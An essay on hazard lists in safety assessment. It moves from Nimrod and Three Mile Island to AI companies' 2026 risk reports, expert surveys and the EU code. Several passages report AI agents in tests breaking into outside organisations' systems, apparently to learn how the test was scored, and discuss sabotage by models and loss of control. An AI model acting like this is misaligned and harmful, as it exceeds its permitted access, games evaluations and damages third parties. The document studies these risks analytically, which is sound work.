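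This reasoning can be sound. A bridge that can carry a 40-tonne lorry can carry a car, because the car is a smaller load of the same kind. But a small leak in a reactor differs from a large break in more than size.

| | Large pipe break | Small leak |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How fast it develops | Extremely fast | Often much more slowly |
| What has to respond | Automatic equipment | Often the operators |
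| How often to expect it | Very rarely | Much more often |
| Attention before 1979 | Extensive study | Too little |

At Three Mile Island, a relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The indicator light in the control room showed only that the system had sent a signal to close the valve, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. The leak went on for more than two hours. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that the emergency procedure for a stuck valve didn't mention that water would keep escaping until someone closed a second valve. The operators also cut back the emergency cooling. The commission concluded that the accident would have been relatively insignificant if they had left the cooling on in the early stages.

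A smaller failure can be more dangerous than a larger one, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a huge pipe breaks once in 100,000 years of running a reactor, and the automatic systems then fail one time in 100. This causes severe damage once in 10 million years. Now suppose a valve sticks open once in 100 years, and the operators then make the wrong decision one time in 100. This causes severe damage once in 10,000 years, a thousand times as often. The people who ranked pipe breaks first were comparing the initial failures, when they needed to compare the risk of severe damage from each.

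They might have ranked the risks differently if they had thought more about the operators. An official at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) told the inquiry that people had seen the operator as "a force for good". On this view, operators could only improve matters, so leaving them out of the analysis was cautious. As a result, the analysis did not consider how operators could make things worse.

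An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which supplied the reactor's steam system, had noticed this pathway. Thirteen months earlier, he wrote a memo about a similar incident in which operators had mistakenly turned off the emergency cooling. He warned that the same error could cause a very serious accident in other circumstances and urged that operators get clear instructions, but no new instructions followed. GAO's *Three Mile Island* (1980), in which Congress's audit office reviewed eight investigations, likewise notes that the NRC had known about many of the deficiencies for some time but hadn't considered most of them important.

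The case also counts partly against long lists. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island warned that regulations as voluminous and complex as the NRC's could make plants less safe, because utilities spent immense effort on complying and then equated compliance with safety. It also explained that the NRC could label a problem that affected several plants "generic" and then license a plant without solving it. The regulators had therefore concentrated too narrowly on one kind of accident while also imposing too much paperwork.

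### What an inquiry can establish

One well-documented accident is enough to refute a claim that something always works. H73 shows that naming a grave hazard does not guarantee that someone will deal with it. Three Mile Island shows that controlling the worst imaginable failure does not always control less severe ones.

Inquiries can't show how often long hazard lists lead to disaster, because they examine only the projects that went wrong. Suppose 900 of every 1,000 projects have long lists, 100 have short ones, and 1% of each group end in disaster. Investigators would then write nine reports about projects with long lists and one about a project with a short list. Someone who read all ten might well blame long lists, although in this example length makes no difference. Inquiries also miss the accidents that long lists prevent, such as when an engineer replaces a valve because of the two-hundredth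 row of a hazard log.

Hindsight also limits what these inquiries can show. Haddon-Cave's team knew to look for H73, but in 2004 it was one of many open hazards, most of which never destroyed an aircraft. An inquiry can also find a real defect that made no difference to the outcome, such as the order of the smoke checklist on Swissair 111. The Nimrod review concluded that a careful safety case would have prevented the loss of XV230, but this is a judgement about what other people would have found, and nobody can rerun the assessment to check it.

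A fairer test would start with the hazard lists rather than the accidents. Researchers could take a random sample of old safety cases, have experts grade how well each one treated its gravest hazards, and only then look at what happened to the equipment. Major accidents are so rare that the sample would need to be very large, but researchers could use near misses and emergency repairs as substitutes.

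### Two opposite failures

The Nimrod's assessors listed the fatal hazard but didn't treat it as grave. At Three Mile Island, the regulators knew to fear a loss of cooling water but neglected the pathway that caused it because another looked worse. Ranking hazards by severity and finishing work on the worst first is the obvious remedy for the Nimrod failure, but done carelessly, it leads people to neglect hazards that only look less severe, as the regulators did at Three Mile Island.

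It helps to rank hazards by their worst possible outcome and its likelihood, rather than by how dramatic the initial fault looks. A stuck valve would then have ranked near the top. But assessors have to imagine the whole pathway from fault to disaster before they can rank it, and people who assumed that operators could only help were unlikely to do so. An AI company would make a similar mistake if it prepared for one spectacular kind of misuse and assumed that the same safeguards would stop slower or more ordinary routes to the same harm.

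In both cases there was also a warning that should have changed the ranking. In November 2004, during work on the safety case, a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod, which according to the review should have been a "wake up call". Babcock & Wilcox had its engineer's memo. The Three Mile Island commission called this a lack of "closure", meaning that people raised and sometimes studied important safety issues but didn't resolve them. Changing the length of the list would not have fixed this. Assessors could instead report on the first page which of their gravest hazards are still open, who is responsible for each, and which recent incidents have made them reconsider the order. The ministry would then have seen that nobody had finished assessing the risk of a catastrophic fire.

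## What frontier-model risk reports cover and what they missed

Companies that build frontier models now publish long documents about the models' dangers. Anthropic is the most useful case because it published a risk report in February 2026 and a second in August that corrected the first. We can therefore check how the assessors had treated a hazard that later came to light. Anthropic found no clear sign that anyone had exploited this hazard.

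### System cards and risk reports

OpenAI publishes system cards describing the tests and known hazards of its major models. Google DeepMind calls its version a model card, and in November 2025 it added a separate report on severe risks from Gemini 3 Pro.

Anthropic publishes system cards as well as risk reports. In the February report, Anthropic explained that the newer type of document goes further in three ways:

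- It covers safeguards and security as well as the models.
- It covers the whole company, including models that only its staff use.
- It gives an overall rating for each category of risk.

For example, a system card can report that a model knows a lot of biology, but a risk report has to assess how much danger remains, given the company's filters and who can use the model.

Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. The February report was just over 100 pages long and the August report was 186, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

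Many harms fall outside these reports' main categories. In September, Anthropic (2026) published a separate account of how people had tried to misuse its models, covering seven areas: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons and distillation (training a model on another model's outputs). Only biological misuse clearly matches a category in the risk reports. In October, the company published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), about models that had done things they shouldn't have on real websites, including some run by US government agencies.

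Anthropic watches for a long list of harms but covers them in several documents, which keeps the risk report from filling up with minor items. However, someone who reads only the risk report can't compare its risks with those the company handles elsewhere.

### How companies choose which risks to track

Anthropic, which keeps its list short to avoid spreading itself thin, gives four criteria for its choices in an appendix to the February report:

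1. The risk combines high potential damage with a high likelihood of that damage.
2. AI clearly adds to the danger from other technologies and background conditions.
3. The scenario holds up against history. Attacks that have been rare or less damaging in the past get lower priority, unless there is a specific reason to expect AI to change that.
4. Other factors favour it, such as whether work on this risk would help with others, and whether early warning signs would be hard to spot.

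The first criterion resembles a calculation of expected damage, the probability of each harm times its size. With invented numbers, a 0.1% chance of 10 million deaths gives an expected 10,000 deaths, five times as many as a 20% chance of 10,000 deaths. Anthropic sometimes makes rough estimates like this and sometimes reasons informally. The appendix names several concerns that didn't become priorities, including child safety, job losses and cyberattacks, and describes the research that addresses them. It doesn't score them, so outsiders can't check how close any of them came to being a priority.

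OpenAI set five criteria for which risks to track in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework. A risk should be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what was possible before, and either sudden or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Risks that could be severe but don't yet meet the criteria go on a second list for further research.

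In the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind looks for the main ways a model could cause severe harm, then for the minimum abilities a model would need to do so. A model that has those abilities triggers closer study and stronger protection.

| Kind of harm | Anthropic, 2026 risk reports | OpenAI, 2025 framework | Google DeepMind, 2025 framework |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
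| Biological and chemical weapons | Two categories | Tracked | Tracked |
| Automated AI research | One category | Tracked | Tracked |
| Cyberattacks | Handled elsewhere | Tracked | Tracked |
| AI acting against its developer's intentions | One category | On the research list | Included, with an exploratory approach |
| Large-scale manipulation of people | Handled elsewhere | Handled elsewhere | Tracked |

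The three companies' short lists match on weapons and automated research but differ on cyberattacks and manipulation. These differences suggest that what belongs on a short list of the gravest risks isn't obvious, even to well-informed companies.

Some of the disagreement comes from the companies' different criteria. OpenAI's requirement that a risk be measurable favours risks that someone can build a test for. Anthropic gives extra weight to threats with few early warning signs, which are often the hardest to measure. A danger that nobody knows how to test for could therefore rank higher on Anthropic's list but be left off OpenAI's.

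Companies can also redefine a risk after putting it on the list. In May, Anthropic (2026) revised its threshold for novel weapons "to better track the threat model of concern". The threshold changed from AI that could "significantly help" dangerous groups to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic acknowledged in August that its models may give such groups significant help but judged that they didn't meet the new threshold. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), says the new wording describes a reasonable main scenario but worries about looking only at that one. Anthropic had changed the policy again before the August report, with version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) taking effect on 8 July.

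In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, outside researchers Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. One of the most common gaps was the lack of a systematic way to find unknown risks, which a company with a short list of risks needs most. But the researchers graded written policies, so a company could raise its score by writing more without getting better at finding hazards.

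### Where the February report spent its pages

The February report has one chapter for each of its four threat models. Anthropic uses "threat model" to mean a risk category and the ways it could lead to catastrophe. The page counts below come from the table of contents.

| Threat model | Pages | Share | Anthropic's rating of the risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sabotage by an AI model | 45 | 61% | Very low but not negligible |
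| Automated research | 5 | 7% | Very low |
| Known kinds of chemical and biological weapons | 17 | 23% | Very low but not negligible |
| Novel chemical and biological weapons | 7 | 9% | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

Novel weapons got the highest rating, but their chapter is the second shortest. Anthropic describes them as weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19. Five of the chapter's headings, from safeguards to future plans, start on page 84, so the overall assessment of that risk takes up less than a page, compared with about 14 pages for sabotage.

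This is very different from an even split, which would have given each threat about 18 pages. So at least in this document, a short list didn't lead the assessors to treat every item alike or to write most about the risk they rated highest.

Much of the sabotage chapter's length probably comes from work Anthropic had already done and could include with little effort. The company had promised a sabotage report for every model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, and it published one for Claude Opus 4.6 earlier that month. Many headings in Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* recur in the February document, some word for word. A chapter can also be short because there isn't much to describe. For novel weapons, the only current safeguard in the summary table was continued monitoring of what the models could do.

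It is also reasonable to study sabotage closely, because an AI model that tampered with safety research could make all the other catastrophes more likely. In Anthropic's example, sabotage raises the likelihood of a global catastrophe by half, so its expected harm is about half that of the catastrophe itself. This supports a long chapter on sabotage, but by the same reasoning the other threats deserve at least as much attention.

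The seven pages on novel weapons could also summarise a year of laboratory work, and the chapter would be shorter if Anthropic left out anything it considered too dangerous to publish. The report had no chapter on minor harms, so they can't explain why the chapters were short. If anything took space from novel weapons, it was another catastrophic risk.

### An outside review of the shortest chapter

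METR reviewed the five pages on automated research, along with some unpublished information from Anthropic, and concluded that the chapter didn't adequately support its rating of "very low". The chapter overlooked partial automation and relied on a survey about how staff used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence because the sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and people find it hard to give well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

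METR would probably have disagreed with the rating if it had seen only the evidence in the original report. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field of research. The rating was probably right, but Anthropic's argument for it was weak. A reader who checks only whether the predicted catastrophe happened would miss this kind of weakness.

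Critics of long checklists fear that they lead to thin analysis of grave risks. This looks like such an analysis, but it appeared in a document with only four categories. More pages would have helped only if they contained better evidence. The miscounted answer was a clerical mistake that could have been corrected without adding text. METR's review covers only this chapter, so it can't show whether the longer chapters were better.

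Six months later, in August, Anthropic judged that AI had not yet doubled the pace of progress, its threshold for concern about automated research, but it was less confident than before because its clearest tests no longer registered improvements. METR then reviewed the chapter on automated research too, this time with a private version of the report and a large amount of unpublished data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

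Some outside reviews are less thorough. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call theirs "relatively lightweight". They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

### Eleven months without biological filters

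The most important correction in the August report concerned biological weapons. Anthropic uses automatic filters to stop its models from helping anyone make them. From May 2025 to April 2026, these filters were off on the platforms where outside contractors produce training data by talking to the models and judging their answers. The Next Web reports that about 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges.

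The gap had existed for nine months when Anthropic published its February report. The company now admits that the report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", and has raised its rating of the risk its models posed at that time from "very low" to "low".

Anthropic later had one of its models read everything people had typed on the platforms in those months and flag harmful biological content.

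| Flagged conversations | Number |
| --- | --- |
| From Anthropic's own teams | 757 |
| From deliberate safety tests | 378 |
| From anyone else | 62 |
| Total | 1,197 |

Staff read all 62 unexplained conversations and a random sample of 30 from the safety tests. They found no clearly concerning misuse, although a handful of conversations covered knowledge with both peaceful and harmful uses. Anthropic thinks the gap very probably didn't increase real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. But it wrote that the discovery made it more likely there were "other, similar issues unknown to us".

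The omission was in one of the four priority categories, known kinds of weapons, which takes up 17 pages of the February report. The report's contents page lists filters, monitoring, access controls, a reward scheme for people who report weaknesses, and protection of the model itself. The assessors had the right category and studied the right safeguard, but left out a place where the safeguard wasn't running.

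Neither side of the debate about checklists easily explains this gap. A long list can't have caused it, because Anthropic deliberately kept its list short. The usual complaint about short lists, that they leave out a whole category, doesn't apply either, because adding discrimination, fraud and deepfakes to the report would not have revealed the gap.

A different kind of list might have revealed it. The assessors could have started by listing every place where people can use the models and asking whether the filters were on in each. That question has a definite answer, which an engineer could probably check quickly. In the simple model of an assessor's time, long lists work best for hazards like this, which are easy to recognise once somebody has mentioned them. The engineer would still have to test the filters rather than assume they were on. The Nimrod's assessors credited the aircraft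 with fire protection that it didn't have, and a ticked box next to "contractor platforms" could have been wrong in the same way.

It's easy to think of the right inventory after the fact. An inventory of all of Anthropic's systems might contain hundreds of rows with nothing wrong, and people give up too soon when the targets they're searching for are rare.

### What the first readers noticed

Most early coverage of the August report focused on subjects other than the filters. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* begins with Model 2, an unreleased model that seemed more powerful than Anthropic's best public one. It then turns to the higher rating for misalignment (AI acting against its developers' intentions) and doesn't mention the filters. SiliconANGLE also led with Model 2, as did the OECD's *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk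 in Latest Model Report* (2026), an AI-generated summary in an international database of AI incidents.

The Next Web put the filters in its headline and called them the most serious thing in the report. Its reporter found them in Section 4, well after the misalignment chapter, which runs from page 17 to at least page 83. SiliconANGLE published its article the evening the report came out. At two minutes a page, reading all 186 pages takes more than six hours.

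This is weak evidence that readers miss the gravest risk in a long document. Journalists may have read about the filters and decided that a closed gap with no known victims mattered less than the news of a secret model and a raised rating. The report also had no short version to compare with.

The summaries can also mislead readers about why a model wasn't released. According to the OECD's database, Anthropic won't release Model 2 because of increased concerns about misalignment and cybersecurity. Anthropic told Axios that Model 2 is one of the exploratory versions it routinely trains and doesn't intend to release. Someone who relied on the summary would have learnt about the right model but might have misunderstood why Anthropic kept it private.

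Anthropic also gave a copy of its own model Mythos 5 access to internal documents, messages and code, and asked it whether the draft chapter on misalignment misrepresented or omitted anything. In a review that took 24 minutes, the model described the chapter as largely faithful. It also criticised one part as "more reassuring than the full record supports" and objected that Anthropic had completely redacted an especially informative incident. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published them. The model has an obvious conflict of interest, which it acknowledged, but the exercise suggests that AI could quickly check long assessments for omissions. This review could only find omissions within the misalignment chapter, which didn't cover biological filters.

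### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR investigated and found that about 700 agents had joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the test was scored. Anthropic started searching its own records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, according to a letter from the office of US Rep. Casar. Anthropic soon found that Claude models had broken into outside organisations' systems during tests.

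Meta and Google then confirmed similar incidents, as reported in CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

Whether the companies' earlier assessments covered these incidents depends on how broadly one reads the categories. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both listed cyberattacks, but their frameworks set thresholds for a model's capabilities, such as how much it could help an attacker. The break-ins depended more on how the agents behaved during a test and whether the test environment kept them away from real systems.

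Anthropic's February report had no chapter on cyberattacks. Its sabotage chapter was about a model that makes a future catastrophe more likely by tampering with the organisation it works in. A model that attacks a stranger's computer to pass a test doesn't fit that definition well. One of the eight pathways covers a model that copies itself elsewhere and operates independently, but that isn't what happened either.

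| Company | Were cyberattacks on its list? | What happened during tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Yes | Agents broke into Hugging Face |
| Google | Yes | Gemini entered three companies' systems |
| Anthropic | No, it handled them elsewhere | Claude models entered outside systems in four incidents |

So the break-ins happened whether or not cyberattacks were on the company's list. Three companies are too few to show that the list made no difference, and nobody has published comparable break-in rates. A company with cyberattacks on its list might also run more cybersecurity tests, which would give its models more chances to break into something.

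Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames a failure of operational security and two kinds of bad behaviour: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The company says it had described both behaviours in earlier system cards. If so, the broader system cards contained the warning, but the narrower risk report didn't develop it into a pathway to harm. As with the engineer's memo before Three Mile Island, people had noticed the problem but hadn't worked out what it might cause.

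The February report missed an incident that had already happened. In one of the four incidents, in January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, the model at the centre of that report, broke into someone else's system. Anthropic discovered this only in August, according to the company's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). It could therefore truthfully write in February that its security monitoring had detected no incident that might involve "a seriously misaligned goal".

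The January incident also predates an outside assessment, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in its pilot study of the risks from AI agents working inside those companies. METR was looking at only one kind of risk, but it couldn't have learnt about the January break-in from Anthropic, which hadn't found it yet. A narrow scope doesn't help much if nobody has searched the records that contain the evidence.

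Anthropic's search for more cases was itself a tiered assessment:

1. It first searched about 141,000 records of tests in which it believed a model could have reached the internet. This turned up three incidents but missed a set of records that belonged in the search.
2. While preparing material for METR, staff noticed the missing set and found the January incident in it.
3. They then screened about 481 million records for signs of internet access, and the screen flagged 9.2 million, or about 2%.
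4. Claude reviewed those 9.2 million. It found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

The narrow search was quick but missed one of the four cases. The broad search took far more computing and found nothing new, but it was still useful, because until Anthropic had done it, nobody could say whether there were many more incidents. Software can screen hundreds of millions of records, which a human assessor can't, so working through a long list may be getting easier when a computer can answer the questions.

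### A risk without a chapter

Cyberattacks still had no chapter, rating or threshold in the August report, but a post on a security blog, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), calls them "the single heaviest driver of change in the whole document". They contributed to decisions about how long to keep customers' data and how to protect models from being copied, and they were the main reason for the higher misalignment rating.

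The UK's AI Security Institute ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times in late July, with the models' usual safeguards removed and internet access allowed. In ten runs, models acted against real targets on their own initiative. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Claude Mythos 5 and two by an OpenAI model. Anthropic had not yet seen the records of those runs when it published its August report.

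Anthropic raised its misalignment rating from "very low" to "low" while stating that its own arguments "likely still support" a rating of "very low". According to Claude's review, senior people at the company disagreed about the change. Raising the rating was cautious, but it also shows how little the detailed argument settled, since a few incidents outside the main argument were enough to change a rating that a chapter of more than 60 pages had supported.

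Mowshowitz finds it odd to leave cyberattacks out of the main threats. He understands the argument that they might not be catastrophic enough on their own, but thinks that in practice a company has to deal with them. Anthropic would presumably reply that it does. It held Mythos 5 back from general release because of the model's offensive cyber abilities, and released a version with broader filters instead. This was one of its most drastic safety decisions of the year, and it concerned a risk that wasn't on its list of priorities. A risk left out of the report hasn't always been neglected, though the omission leaves outsiders without an overall rating to dispute.

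### Eight pathways and everything else

The August report makes an explicit argument that its list of pathways is long enough. For each kind of misalignment, Anthropic breaks the risk down into three factors:

risk = probability that it occurs × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

In an invented example, eight pathways each have a 1% chance of occurring, would do 100 units of harm, and face safeguards that stop 80% of that harm. Each has a risk of 0.01 × 100 × 0.2, or 0.2 units, so together they total 1.6 units. A ninth pathway that nobody thought of has the same probability and harm but no safeguards, so its risk is 1 unit, more than half the total of the other eight. An unlisted pathway can therefore matter more than a listed one even if it is no more likely, because nobody has built anything to stop it.

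Anthropic covers this possibility in about two pages of the chapter, under the heading "Threat modeling is sufficient". Mowshowitz disagrees that it is sufficient. He thinks the eight pathways are a sensible list of things that could go wrong, but that ruling them out doesn't rule out everything else. In his view, the list would be good evidence about unexpected dangers only if Anthropic hadn't planned its defences around it. Similarly, a teacher who gives students eight exam questions in advance learns little from their marks about how they would do on a ninth.

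He also points out that Anthropic defines "severe" misalignment as the kind that could contribute to one of its priority pathways, so a danger outside those pathways can't count as severe, however much harm it could do. Over time, people who use the definition may come to treat the chosen examples as the only threats that matter, much as happened with large pipe breaks at nuclear plants before 1979.

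The argument is logically persuasive, but it applies to every finite list, however long. A company could keep the short list and test how complete it is. For instance, it could ask outsiders who haven't seen the list to write their own, then count the serious pathways that appear only on theirs. It could also record each near miss and check whether an existing pathway covers it. The February report did poorly on this second test because its analysis covered neither the filter gap nor the January break-in.

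### Culture as a rival explanation

David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned by early October 2026 and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). OpenAI replied that it is strengthening its controls and slows down when needed.

Robinson's explanation competes with both worries about checklists. If a company's leaders don't want to hear about a danger, the length of the list hardly matters. The evidence from accidents fits this well, since BP's managers and the Nimrod's assessors had warnings they didn't act on. Robinson was also better placed than almost anyone to see how OpenAI's findings turned into published text.

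But this is one person's account, given as he was leaving his job, and OpenAI disputes the implication that it isn't careful enough. "Culture" could also mean anything from tight deadlines to staff who are afraid to speak up. Tight deadlines would cause crowding out in the usual way, by giving assessors too few hours, so his explanation may partly overlap with the objection to long checklists.

The cultural explanation fits Anthropic's filter gap less well. Nothing in the public account suggests that anyone raised the problem and met resistance, and once the company knew, it published the numbers and lowered its opinion of its earlier report. It still overlooked the gap for eleven months, even with a short list, which suggests that even a willing organisation needs to check systematically where each safeguard is running.

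## Expert surveys and legal lists of the gravest AI risks

A short list of grave risks helps only if someone can identify those risks in advance. AI companies choose them by their own criteria, and their lists differ. Alternatives include asking a large panel of experts and letting lawmakers decide.

### How 272 experts scored 24 risks

A Delphi study polls experts in repeated rounds. After each round, participants see how the others answered and why, without names, and can change their own answers. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study with three rounds, held between September and November 2025. The 272 experts came from 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds. About 45% of those who named an employer worked at universities, and only nine people worked at frontier AI companies.

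Participants needed at least two years' experience in the field or three substantial contributions to it. The researchers tracked 826 invitations, 20% of which led to a completed survey. Other participants nominated themselves. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may worry about it more than other experts do.

The 24 risks come from a taxonomy that condenses 1,725 entries from 74 earlier lists. Participants rated only the risks they knew about, so 163 people rated the lack of transparency in AI systems but only 34 rated environmental harm.

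For each risk, participants divided 100 points among five levels of harm, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. The levels had definitions for ten kinds of harm, including damage to privacy, civil rights and democracy. These are the definitions for two of the ten.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 |
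| 2. Minor | Serious injuries but no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more |

MIT FutureTech, one of the research groups behind the study, says that if a risk could cause several kinds of harm, participants had to use the highest level that applied. So a risk could count as catastrophic because of financial losses alone. At $10 million per life, close to the figure US agencies use, a million deaths would be valued at $10 trillion, or 100 times the financial threshold.

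The severity score is an average of the five levels, weighted by their probabilities. In an example from MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood*, a risk with a 20% chance of negligible harm, 30% minor, 30% substantial, 15% severe and 5% catastrophic scores 2.55.

This average can make a risk with no chance of catastrophe look nearly as bad as one with a large chance, because it counts the step from severe to catastrophic as one point, the same as the step from negligible to minor. One participant gave discrimination a 70% chance of substantial harm, a 30% chance of severe harm, and therefore no chance of catastrophe. That answer scores 3.3, while the highest average for any risk was 3.49. The probability of catastrophe is a better guide to which risks are gravest.

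### The highest-ranked risks

Participants judged each risk twice. They first assumed that companies and governments would add no new safeguards against AI risks, and then that they would make cost-effective efforts to reduce them. The table shows the five risks with the highest severity scores.

| Risk | Severity score | Chance of catastrophe, no new safeguards | Chance of catastrophe, cost-effective safeguards |
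| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% | Between 5% and 10% |

The severity scores are within 0.05 of each other, and the top five depends on the measure.

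| Measure | Risks in the top five |
| --- | --- |
| Severity score, no new safeguards | Dangerous capabilities, competition, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, false information |
| Chance of catastrophe, cost-effective safeguards | Dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, concentration of power |
| Experts' own top concerns | Weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, disinformation and influence, loss of a shared reality, dangerous capabilities |

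Dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and concentration of power rank in the top five on every measure, while six other risks do so on only one. An assessor with room for five risks could therefore choose these three with some confidence, but the choice of the other two would depend on how they measured gravity.

For the last row, all the experts could pick up to three of the 24 risks. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks, which only 26.8% picked. If everyone had picked three at random, about 12.5% would have picked each risk. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth among these concerns but 20th by severity.

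The averages also hide disagreement. Experts differed most on the probability of catastrophe, and a few high answers can raise an average a lot. If nine people say 1% and a tenth says 50%, the average is 5.9%. Saeri and colleagues found more disagreement about risks with no track record, including dangerous capabilities and concentration of power, which are two of the three risks that appear in every top five.

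### Whether all 24 risks could be catastrophic

With no new safeguards, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. Even with cost-effective safeguards, it put all 24 above 5%. Taken literally, these estimates mean that none of the risks is minor enough to drop from the list.

There are several reasons not to take it literally. If the 24 risks were independent and each had a 5% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe in five years would be 71%. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask about this combined probability, and they warn that the outcomes are probably correlated. The categories also overlap. An attack with a biological weapon made with AI's help would fit under both weapons and dangerous capabilities, and some experts might also blame it on competition or weak regulation. Cutting one of two overlapping categories may therefore lose very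 little.

Partition dependence may also have raised the estimates, because an even split of 100 points over five levels assigns 20 to catastrophe. Someone who believed the chance was 0.1%, but moved only three-quarters of the way from 20% to that figure, would answer about 5%. The study didn't test for this, but the possibility is a reason to doubt that the least likely catastrophes on the list have a 5% chance.

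Forecasting tournaments have produced much lower estimates, from 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, but for catastrophes that kill around 800 million people. Saeri and colleagues say their results are within a factor of ten of estimates from forecasting platforms. If 5% is ten times too high, the true figure is 0.5%. That would still be large for a harm on this scale, since a 0.5% chance of a million deaths means 5,000 expected deaths.

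### What the panel's numbers imply for a shorter list

Even if every risk deserves some attention, some may deserve more than others. Suppose an assessor has 100 hours for the 24 risks, and each hour is as likely to expose a flaw as in the earlier model of an assessor's time. Suppose too that a flaw in any of the five risks that stayed above 10% matters twice as much as a flaw in any of the others, which roughly matches the panel's estimates. The best plan is then a tiered assessment, with about 15 hours on each of the five and 1.3 hours on each of the other 19.

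If the five mattered 2.7 times as much, the best plan would be to spend nothing on the other 19. The case for cutting the list therefore depends on whether the ratio is 2 or 2.7, and the survey isn't precise enough to settle that. For dangerous capabilities alone, the 95% interval for the chance of catastrophe without new safeguards runs from 16.9% to 26.4%. Screening may also reveal that the assessor ranked the risks wrongly, a benefit the model leaves out.

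The panel estimated the danger from all AI worldwide, not from one system, so an assessor reviewing software that schedules hospital appointments can leave out biological weapons despite the 12% estimate. A company with a general-purpose model has less justification for doing so, because people can use the model for almost anything. The panel gave developers of such models high or primary responsibility for nearly all 24 risks.

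The survey also didn't ask which safeguards would work, so studying a high-ranked risk isn't always the best use of an assessor's time. Some entries are causes of harm rather than kinds of harm. In Burnham's *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, Peter Slattery, one of the researchers, calls competition "an instrumental risk that creates other risks". An assessor might cut competition because it doesn't kill anyone directly, and then miss why a company rushed its tests. Regulators made a similar mistake before Three Mile Island by comparing only the initial faults.

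### How the EU chooses

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI (GPAI), combines a short list with a long one. The code is voluntary, and companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed. The experts who led the drafting say in a statement published with the *Safety & Security Chapter* that they assumed the chapter's obligations would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

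Signatories must always assess four risks:

1. *Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm.* The model makes attacks or accidents easier or worse.
2. *Loss of control.* People can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down the model.
3. *Cyber offence.* The model enables sophisticated attacks on a large scale, including on critical infrastructure.
4. *Harmful manipulation.* The model helps someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

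They must also compile their own list, for which the code gives a wider set of about a dozen examples, including major accidents, public mental health, discrimination, privacy, the environment, democratic processes and concentration of power. A risk from this wider set counts as "systemic" only if it is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. The code also lists 37 possible sources of risk to consider: 14 capabilities, 10 tendencies such as discriminatory bias, and 13 circumstances such as weak security.

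The code has a long checklist, but it is designed to keep companies from dividing their effort evenly across the items, which is what makes long checklists harmful. Under the code, the depth of an assessment should be proportionate to the risk, and model testers should have enough time, with at least 20 working days given as appropriate for most risks and test methods. If companies follow this, adding a risk to the list also adds time to study it. This could prevent much of the crowding out, which happens only when the total time is fixed.

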